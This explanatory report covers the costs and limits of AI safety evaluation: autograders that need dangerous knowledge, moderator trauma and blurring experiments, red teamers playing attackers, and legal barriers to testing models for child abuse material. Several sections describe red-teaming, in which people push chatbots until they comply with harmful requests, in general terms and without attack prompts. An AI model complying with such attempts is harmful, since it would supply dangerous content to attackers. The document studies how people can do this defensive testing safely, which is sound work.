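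Choosing disagreements also exposes the experts to more dangerous answers. A random 200 would contain about two, while the targeted 200 would contain at least six, including six that a grader had already missed. A collection of those would interest an attacker, so the developer should probably give the job to fewer and more trusted people than it would for a random check.

### Does the grader have to know the secret?

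A model needs knowledge of what works to distinguish a working answer from a broken one. So a developer that builds a good autograder may be creating a model with the dangerous knowledge it wants to keep from people.

For classifiers, the usual reply is that the models they are built from already had the knowledge. Anthropic built its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and later ones from a smaller model. Someone who stole such a classifier would probably gain little that the guarded model didn't already contain. A probe adds even less, since it is only a set of numbers for interpreting another model's internal signals and is useless without that model.

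The reply is weaker for the other parts of the system. The helpful-only model that writes the examples will answer anyone who gets hold of it, and OpenAI lists theft of this model among the risks its security controls are meant to reduce. The synthetic answers and rubrics are also hazardous, because together they form a library of dangerous questions with model answers and grading criteria. A developer could delete the library after training, but its engineers would then struggle to work out why the classifier made a particular mistake.

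The reply also doesn't work for a model that never had the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* filtered dangerous biology out of its models' training text. Such models could hardly write realistic examples or judge whether an answer was correct, so a developer that filtered its training text this way would have to keep a more knowledgeable model to do the grading.

How much knowledge a grader needs depends on its task. OpenAI's first-stage classifier only has to detect whether text is about biology, and the small filter in *Deep Ignorance* could flag suspect documents without being able to write them. Deciding whether an answer breaks a written rule takes more knowledge, and deciding whether the answer would work in practice takes the most. A developer can therefore use models with little knowledge for most of the sorting and reserve the knowledgeable grader for the few answers that are left. The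 developer would have to guard that grader as closely as the helpful-only model, and would still need experts to check the grades.

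## Content moderators: harm from exposure and experiments in showing less

Experts who audit an AI grader read a small share of the text it has sorted, but that share includes much of the worst. Social media content moderators have been in a similar position for years. Software removes what it can recognize, and moderators judge much of the rest, including beheadings, animal cruelty and child abuse. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) report that moderators assess roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day and typically spend less than 30 seconds on each.

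### How much harm, and to how many people

In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators. Each could expect at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The case never went to trial, so no court decided how many moderators the work had made ill.

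In a later case, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Nairobi filed diagnoses in December 2024 from Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. CNN reported that 144 of the 185 people in the case had volunteered for assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD. That is about 117 people, or 63% of all the claimants even if none of the 41 who weren't assessed had severe PTSD. But people who are ill have more reason to sue, so the share among all moderators could be much lower. The claimants were also in a dispute over losing their jobs, which is distressing in itself.

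Facebook's moderators worked largely with pictures and video, but the case closest to AI safety work involved text. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hatred so that OpenAI could train a filter for toxic text. Their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, paid them less than $2 an hour after tax. All four workers he interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The interviews suggest that text alone can harm readers in this way, but four are too few to estimate how often it does.

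Text that is less graphic can also upset people. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares language data for researchers. Its staff had nightmares and felt overwhelmed by the bad news while labeling news articles, a fairly benign task.

Surveys can reach moderators who haven't sued anyone. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues, in which those who saw distressing material more often were also more distressed. Exposure may well have caused the distress, though distressed moderators may also remember more of what they saw. Pendse and colleagues add that "only 93.1%" of the moderators had moderate to severe distress. The word "only" doesn't fit such a high percentage, so the figure may be a mistake. A distress questionnaire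 isn't a diagnosis, and it can pick up the effects of a bad employer as well as bad content. Moderators told reporters that quotas and constant accuracy checks added to the strain.

Das and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "we really do not know" how common PTSD is among moderators. The Nairobi diagnoses make it hard to doubt that some moderators become seriously ill, but they don't show how common such illness is across the profession.

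### Does exposure spoil judgment?

Developers also have a selfish reason to care about this, because worn-out annotators may start to make labeling errors. The evidence for such errors is thinner than the evidence of distress, and much of it is testimony.

Some moderators have reportedly come to believe the fringe theories they were reviewing. Pendse and colleagues cite a law journal article and the work of Casey Newton, a journalist who interviewed more than 100 moderators. These accounts matter because a moderator who agrees with a conspiracy theory will presumably be slower to remove it. But they don't show how many moderators changed their minds, or whether the job was the reason.

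Moderators also told researchers that their reactions dulled over time. This may help them apply the rules more consistently, or it may mean that content has to be more and more shocking before they call it harmful. Interviews about feelings can't show which happens, because people don't notice their own standards slipping.

Employers should have better data. Newton reported that Facebook's moderators had a target of 98% accuracy, so somebody was checking their decisions. But a company that only compared new moderators with experienced ones could miss a decline in accuracy. Suppose five moderators start at 95% accuracy and five at 85%, and a year of the work lowers each one's accuracy by three points. If the weaker five then quit, average accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, even though everyone got worse. To detect the decline, the company would have to track the same people over time, for instance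 by mixing the same kinds of already labeled examples into their work every month.

Red teamers need imagination as well as accuracy. Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that persistent, uncontrollable stress makes people less creative. They suggest that looking after red teamers might therefore help them find more weaknesses, but leave this as a question for future research.

### Blurred images

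Das, Dang and Lease tested whether moderators could do the job while seeing less. They recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each worker nine images to judge. Three showed sex or nudity, three showed violence or gore, and three were harmless. The workers put each image in a category and said whether they would allow it on Facebook.

Some workers saw the images normally, and others saw them through a fixed medium or strong blur. The rest started with the strong blur but could reduce it. One group had a slider, another could click to uncover small areas permanently, and a third could hover the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly. Afterwards, the workers answered questions about their mood and about how they would feel if this were their job.

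| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who would feel "emotionally drained" |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to uncover | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to uncover | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The fixed blurs reduced workers' strain somewhat but made them less accurate. With the adjustable blurs, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with no blur, and no design significantly affected speed. Das and colleagues recommended the hover design, which left workers significantly less exhausted than no blur did. The slider significantly improved positive mood. The clicking itself seems to have tired workers.

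The benefits are less certain than they look in the table. The task took about 14 minutes, so the workers were guessing how a full day would feel. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 30 to 40 people, so the comparison between hovering and no blur would be 7 people out of 38 against 12 out of 30. Negative mood was about the same across designs.

In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried simpler filters on Google's moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then greyscale (76 people) or blurred images (37 people) for another two weeks. They could turn the color back on, or hover over a blurred image to see the original. According to Lewitzka and Takarangi, greyscale improved the moderators' positive mood, blurring worsened it, and neither changed their negative mood. The moderators found the blur frustrating.

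Das and colleagues report that people working in greyscale still flagged the most violent images effectively. They also cite the Google study to support their own finding that a fixed blur lowers accuracy, although other researchers have summarized that study as showing no loss of performance. Because everyone saw the unaltered images first, the novelty of the filter or a different mix of images could explain some of the change in mood.

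Hovering irritated Google's moderators but suited the Mechanical Turk workers. Google's tool showed the original image, while the other uncovered only a small area. But the amount of work may matter more than this difference, because a short delay that is easy to put up with over nine images could be maddening over a thousand.

### Two larger tests

Lewitzka and Takarangi's team ran a more careful test of fixed filters. They randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in color, in greyscale or blurred. The workers decided whether each image broke rules modeled on Facebook's, and rated their mood and anxiety before and after. They then read dull science articles for five minutes, pressing a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

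The task upset people, and the filters made no detectable difference. Mood and anxiety changed by about the same amount in all groups. The blurred group had somewhat more unwanted memories than the group with normal images, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Workers in the blurred group said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, so they may have pictured much of what the blur had removed.

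Real moderators can often choose whether to use a filter, so in a second experiment the team let 365 people pick. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. Half of those who kept the normal images said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose a filter mostly believed it helped, but their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's. In the five minutes of reading, people in both groups had about nine unwanted memories on average. Those who chose a filter found theirs more distressing, perhaps because sensitive people were more likely to choose a filter.

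The filters didn't seem to affect accuracy. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, the average score was about 13.5 in every format. But the test was easy, because the team had chosen levels of blur at which people could still recognize the images. It had also excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14.

These results count against relying on a fixed filter, or on workers' own reports that it helps. They don't rule out the adjustable blurs that Das and colleagues favored, because the workers couldn't change the filter from one image to the next. In the 2020 settlement, Facebook agreed to give moderators tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white. Muting may be more useful than removing color, since moderators told other researchers that sound made disturbing material much worse.

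### Softened text

Blurring a hateful comment just makes it hard to read. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that instead covers the name of the group under attack and uses a language model to paraphrase the offensive parts more mildly. Eighty people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, a second saw them with the targets covered, a third saw the paraphrases, and a fourth saw both changes and could click to see the original words.

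Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in all four groups, and the people who saw paraphrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. They also rated the comments as less severe, but they ended the task no less tired or upset than the people who had read the originals. In interviews, many described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare and kept them from starting to see biased opinions as normal.

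As in the blurring experiments, people thought the protection had helped more than the measurements could confirm. But the study was small and could have missed a moderate benefit. If the groups were equal in size, each had 20 people, and by the formula used earlier for uplift studies, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

The lower severity ratings suggest that people grading a softened version of an AI answer may give it the right yes-or-no label but score its danger too low. Amazon's experts scored attack plans on scales, so a milder-sounding paraphrase might have changed their results even if it left out nothing important.

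### Why technical text is harder to mask

A moderator can often tell from a picture's outline that it is gory, because the rule covers the general kind of thing it shows. But whether instructions would work can depend on one detail, and covering part of the text may hide it. If you cover the times in a travel itinerary, for example, a reader can still see that the trip ends in Lisbon, but not that the second train leaves four minutes before the first one arrives.

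The same goes for a grader judging whether a weapons answer is correct. The quantities, conditions and order of the steps are the hazardous part, but without them the grader can judge only tone and vocabulary. A model that paraphrases the answer may also correct a mistake or introduce one, and the grader would then be judging the paraphrase instead of the original.

Masking could still work for easier decisions. An annotator can tell that a conversation is about biology, or that it belongs in a queue for an expert, with most of the specifics hidden. A developer could also borrow the idea of uncovering text bit by bit and record what each reader uncovers, which would show how much detail each kind of decision requires. Judging whether a whole plan would work would probably require nearly all of the detail.

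When a flagged conversation mixes technical questions with violent fantasies, a developer could mask different parts for different people. The expert checking the technical answer doesn't need to read the fantasies, and the reviewer deciding whether to call the police needs the fantasies but probably not the quantities in the technical answer. Neither would see any connection between the two parts, so someone would occasionally have to read everything.

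### Playing the attacker

Moderators look at what other people have made, while a red teamer has to think up the harmful request, speak as the kind of person who would make it, and keep pushing until the model complies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes a red teamer who said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Participants in Amazon's uplift study did something similar for a day or two, writing their plans in the first person as an attacker.

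Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in this way can cause a kind of harm that watching doesn't. They collected no new data, and much of their case rests on comparisons with other kinds of work. Studies of American veterans found more PTSD symptoms among those who had killed someone, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen. Some actors who played patients for medical students began to have the symptoms they were acting out.

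These comparisons are fairly remote, since a red teamer knows that nobody is being hurt. A closer comparison is a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Their bodies reacted with stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Participants who communicated with her only by text also reacted, but less strongly. The experiment makes it plausible that typing cruel things to a chatbot is stressful at the time, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts.

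Zhang and colleagues, whose research Pendse and colleagues cite, spoke to red teamers who described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Because red teamers prompt the model to produce harmful material, they can't tell themselves, as moderators can, that someone else made it.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers adapt the techniques actors use to leave a role behind. A red teamer could talk with colleagues after a session about how it felt to play the attacker, or work in a separate account and chat program so that closing them marks the end of the work. They also suggest telling red teamers which safety features came out of their findings, because moderators said they coped better when they knew their work had helped someone. None of this is expensive, but they didn't test it on red teamers.

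The protection red teamers get also depends on who employs them. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a company's own staff usually have secure jobs but may not be free to refuse a red-teaming assignment. Contractors may have no health insurance, and volunteers get whatever event organizers decide to provide. Automating the work could leave the remaining people worse off if companies then spend less on support. Pendse and colleagues add that the cases left for humans may be the strangest and most disturbing.

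### What Anthropic tried in 2022

Anthropic took unusual care with workers' exposure to harmful content in an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In it, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to misbehave. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, so a few people had far more exposure than average. A smaller group then reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, with three people rating each one.

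Before starting, the researchers asked people who had worked on user safety at large technology companies how to protect the workers. The researchers then warned everyone what to expect, let red teamers choose their own topics, and encouraged them to take breaks and switch to other tasks. They thought reviewing might be riskier, since reviewers would be reading harmful conversations they hadn't written. So they gave that job to workers they knew better, paid them by the hour rather than by the conversation, and set up a shared Slack channel where they could talk to each other and the researchers. Reviewers could also preview each conversation and skip it.

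In a survey, the reviewers rated how the work had made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average ratings were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for afraid and 1.73 for attentive. Several reviewers said they enjoyed the tasks, and one called them "so fun".

This is encouraging, but the survey was optional and produced only 49 responses from 15 people. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses comes to about 15 points. That could mean 15 mildly upset responses, or four from one person who was very upset every time. The researchers also sent the survey through the Slack channel they used to run the job. The responses carried no names, but a contractor who wanted more work still had a reason to sound cheerful.

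The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. On the five-point scale, agreement among the three reviewers and the original red teamer, corrected for chance, was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no and compared only the reviewers. Nothing suggests that distress caused the disagreement. But such disagreement would make any effect of exposure hard to detect, because a gradual change in one person's standards would look much like an ordinary difference of opinion.

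Letting reviewers skip conversations may also affect the labels. If people skip what upsets them, the worst conversations go to those who mind least, and they may have a different idea of what counts as harmful. A developer that offers this choice should record which conversations people skip and separately check the labels those conversations later receive.

### Harm from CBRN text

None of these surveys and experiments measured the effect of CBRN text separately. Anthropic's reviewers mostly read text involving discrimination, hate speech, violence and bullying, with a little about terrorism. The evidence from moderators isn't a good guide to the effect of CBRN text, which is mostly dry and technical and may not upset its readers.

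There are still reasons to ask them. An expert who understands an answer can picture what it would do, just as participants in the blurring experiments pictured what they couldn't see. A grader may worry about having approved something dangerous, or about knowing things that would make them a target. Red teamers have to play the attacker whatever the subject, and people who review flagged accounts read what users say they want to do.

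A developer could measure this by giving Anthropic's ten-question survey, which takes a minute or two, to CBRN graders and to colleagues grading ordinary chemistry or biology. With a dozen people in each group, the comparison would detect only large differences, but repeating the survey over a year would show whether anyone was getting worse. The people running it would need to withhold individual answers from the graders' managers.

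### When secrecy keeps people from getting help

Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed, and so were those whose employers made mental health services available. Using the services made no significant difference. The people who seek therapy are probably the most distressed, so this doesn't show that therapy is useless. The findings do suggest that talking to coworkers helps, and secrecy can prevent that.

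Companies often require moderators and red teamers to sign nondisclosure agreements. Gillespie and colleagues note that such agreements have kept workers from speaking up about their working conditions. A worker who isn't sure what the agreement covers may also say nothing at home. Compartmentalization can prevent workers from talking even to their colleagues. If only three people may read the most dangerous answers, each can discuss them with only two others, one of whom may be their boss.

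Providing professional counselors doesn't guarantee that people will get help. Some moderators feared that a counselor would report them to their employer, and others didn't want to inflict what they had seen on the counselor. At a public red-teaming event in 2023, the organizers took it as a good sign that nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it.

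Someone with access to secrets has another reason to keep quiet about distress. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens have to watch their staff for warning signs, and an AI developer might reasonably do the same with its graders. But a grader who thinks they could lose their access by admitting to nightmares will hide them. The developer would then not know that an employee with dangerous knowledge was unhappy.

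A counselor with a clearance could hear everything, but would be one more person who knew the secrets, and the worker might see them as part of the security staff. For CBRN text, an ordinary therapist may often be enough, because a grader can say that they read a plan to kill many people and keep thinking about it without mentioning any technical details. A moderator who can't stop seeing a video, by contrast, may need to describe it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that nondisclosure agreements may not cover feelings, in which case red teamers from different companies could support each other. A developer could make this clear by stating in the agreement what people may say and to whom.

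People inside a company can also support each other without sharing the model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 testers shared their discoveries in a Slack channel, but a channel for talking about the work could have a rule against posting answers. This would give people most of the companionship without spreading the hazardous material.

Rotation is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because it adds people who could leak. A developer can instead keep the same few readers and give them other work for part of the week, much as Anthropic suggested to its red teamers. This only works if they can finish the reading in the time left.

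A right to refuse has a similar problem in a small team. Anthropic's reviewers could skip a conversation because someone else would take it, but when one of three cleared graders declines an answer, it goes to one of the other two, who know that a colleague declined it. To make the right meaningful, the developer has to clear more people than it needs on an ordinary day and call on the extra ones only when someone refuses.

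## Child sexual abuse material: testing when the law forbids looking

When a cleared grader declines to read an answer about weapons, a colleague can take it, but nearly everyone at an AI company has to decline to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The law generally forbids them to create or keep it, even to check that a model won't produce it. Some police officers, charity analysts and moderators still have to look at it, which harms their mental health, but most evaluators do their work without seeing any.

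### The law in the United States

Federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of real children, with no exemption for people testing AI models. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images of children who don't exist. As Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains, Congress then wrote a narrower law that covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene. Legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) concludes that the Constitution protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls.

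A tester can't know in advance whether a prompt will produce an image that resembles a real child, or whether a court would later find the image obscene.

Arkansas and some other states exempt this kind of testing from their own possession laws, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that testers could still face prosecution under stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn told the outlet that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while the people they are trying to stop do not. (Edward Condon had complained of three at Los Alamos.)

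She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for testers. According to Newser's summary of her op-ed, she compares their situation to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department began to protect good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. A safe harbor for CSAM would be harder to write, because someone who collects the material could claim to be testing a model. One solution is to decide beforehand who counts as a tester, as Britain has chosen to do.

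### Britain's authorized testers

British developers had much the same problem. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated November 12, 2025, explains that the law either blocked companies from testing or put them at serious legal risk, so they couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, says in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offense even if a model produced a criminal image by accident.

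On the same day, the government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models. An earlier version of the bill had covered only tools for generating abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), sent by a minister to the opposition, explains that the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children.

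The proposal became law on April 29, 2026, as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the relevant sections took effect two months later. They let ministers create a legal defense for testers through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, but they don't themselves authorize anyone to test. Ministers don't appear to have made any such regulations, so more than a year after the announcement, probably nobody is testing under the new law.

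The act lets ministers attach conditions to an authorization, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the testers' wellbeing. An authorization would therefore work somewhat like a clearance combined with need-to-know. It would let a trusted person create illegal material to test a model, and presumably for no other purpose.

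Testing will also be voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. Several members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, that would have required providers of online services, including AI models, to assess the risk of people using them to make these images. The section they wanted to amend became law without it. A company that would have to apply, pay a fee and risk a fine to test its model may choose not to find out whether the model can make these images.

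### Recognizing an image without viewing it

The usual way to find CSAM without viewing it is hash matching. Software turns each image into a hash, a string of numbers that serves as a digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that somebody has already identified as illegal. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only slightly when someone resizes a picture. The software measures the distance *d* between two hashes and reports a match if:

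*d* ≤ *t*

Here *t* is a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies, but it also produces more false matches with unrelated pictures.

British border officers use hash matching to scan travelers' phones and laptops. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a database of millions of files from police investigations. A scan takes about 15 seconds, and a match alerts the officer without showing the picture. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence.

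The scan can't detect an image that isn't in the database, such as a new photograph or one an AI model has just made. Somebody has to look at each new image before its hash can be added. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

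A classifier can recognize new images, but it has to learn from real ones. Engineers who can't legally hold the data need an organization that can, such as a police agency or an authorized charity, to train the classifier on its own computers and report the error rates. Anthropic and the NNSA divided their work on the nuclear classifier in a similar way. Engineers working on abuse images face a similar difficulty, because they can't look at the images the classifier missed to find out why it missed them.

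These classifiers will soon be used much more. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen CSAM in content users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 1,000, a platform that received 10 million harmless pictures a day would have to check 10,000 false alarms a day.

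### Combining two lawful detectors

A developer with no access to illegal images can train one detector on adult pornography and another on ordinary photographs of children, then block any image that sets off both. If each detector caught 90% of abuse images and their mistakes were unrelated, this rule would block 81% of abuse images (0.9 × 0.9). Blocking any image that set off either detector would raise that to 99%, but it would also block ordinary photographs of children.

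The 90% is a guess, because the developer can measure each detector only on lawful pictures. Suppose someone wants to find pictures of dogs driving cars but has only pictures of dogs and pictures of drivers, and trains a detector on each. The driver detector may have learned to detect hands on the wheel, so it would miss a dog that was driving. A picture of a woman driving with a spaniel in the back seat will set off both detectors, even though the dog isn't driving.

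Abuse images may differ from both sets of training pictures in ways that the developer can't see, and the two detectors may fail on the same images. An adult who looks young could cause a false alarm. A developer that bans all sexual images from its product can avoid some of these problems by using only the first detector, which doesn't depend on anyone's age, although that detector was still trained only on pictures of adults.

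### The LAION-5B audit

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that a researcher could learn a lot about a dataset without looking at its images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, his report, audited LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers had used the dataset to train popular image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion.

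Thiel couldn't download the images and look through them, because he might have ended up possessing illegal ones. But he could query the links and their accompanying information, which included a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He used the scores to choose links to check, and PhotoDNA compared the images with known CSAM. He also used the dataset's numerical summaries of the images to find others that closely resembled a match and might be previously unknown CSAM. He reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

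The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, or 31%. The rest weren't necessarily harmless, because an entry couldn't be confirmed if, for example, its link no longer worked. Thiel thought the total was probably a significant undercount, partly because the lists of known images were incomplete and many pictures had disappeared from the web.

Viewing images at random would have been a very poor way to find these, because the suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. A person who viewed 10,000 images would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of seeing one.

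LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. It had used lists from the IWF, the Canadian Centre and others to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside organizations had confirmed. LAION's staff could match the links against the lists without opening them. But other people already had copies of the original dataset, and cleaning it did not change the models that developers had already trained.

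Tech Policy Press notes that a model might produce CSAM even if its training data is clean. Someone has to test the model to find out, and a researcher can't do that by sending links to PhotoDNA.

### Gaps in the tests

Companies therefore rely on substitute tests. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends using lawful content and scenarios close to the illegal ones, and accepts that this limits what the tests can reveal. For example, a company could disconnect the image generator and check whether its filter blocks a forbidden request. This would test the filter, but it wouldn't show what the generator would produce if a request got through.

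WMDP could check its stand-in questions against the 122 questions it had withheld. A company testing for CSAM can't lawfully make a similar comparison, so it can't measure how well its stand-ins track the real danger.

Even a lawful test may produce an illegal image by accident. The company then has to report it to NCMEC or another authority, and the Tech Coalition has written a standard form for this. The form identifies the image as coming from a test, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect or victim. NCMEC's reporting system was already receiving more than 30 million reports a year in early 2024, when Pfefferkorn predicted that AI-generated images would overload it.

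The Tech Coalition also worries that the public will misread the results. It points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher rate than 500 in 10 million, and that a company that expects criticism for a high count may test less. Its members have an interest in this argument, but it is still a good one. The argument is also a reason to publish the number of attempts, so that outsiders can work out the rate.

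### Relying on a few authorized people

CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) describes the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as one of the few organizations licensed to search for child sexual abuse material. In 2025 the IWF confirmed that 311,610 reports contained or linked to such material, or about 850 a day. If ministers also authorized it to test AI models, its staff would have to add this to their existing work and repeat the tests for each major new version. Developers might have to wait for testing, and since it is voluntary, some would presumably release their models without waiting.

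Such a small group is also hard to check. If an analyst puts a harmless picture on a hash list by mistake, every platform that uses the list may block it, and few outsiders can look at the original and correct the error. Adding authorized testers would spread the work and allow second opinions, but would also expose more people to the material.

### Why weapons text is different

A developer could apply Thiel's method to CBRN text by sending suspicious answers to an authorized organization and getting back a yes or no. It would work less well, because matching against a list can't catch reworded instructions. An analyst can also usually judge an abuse image at a glance, but rarely a weapons plan.

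Verdicts on images are also safer to share. An engineer who is told that a particular link leads to CSAM learns nothing about how to hurt anyone, whereas even yes-or-no labels from NNSA could have revealed secrets.

The strongest reason for zero exposure to CSAM is that each new copy of an image violates the child again. AI-generated images can do this too. The IWF found one web page with links to models made to imitate 128 named victims. A weapons answer, by contrast, hurts other people only if someone acts on it, so a few trusted experts can read it without harming a victim. The law usually allows this outside classified subjects. A developer that kept all its staff from reading such answers would be choosing the same gaps in its tests that the law forces on people testing for CSAM.
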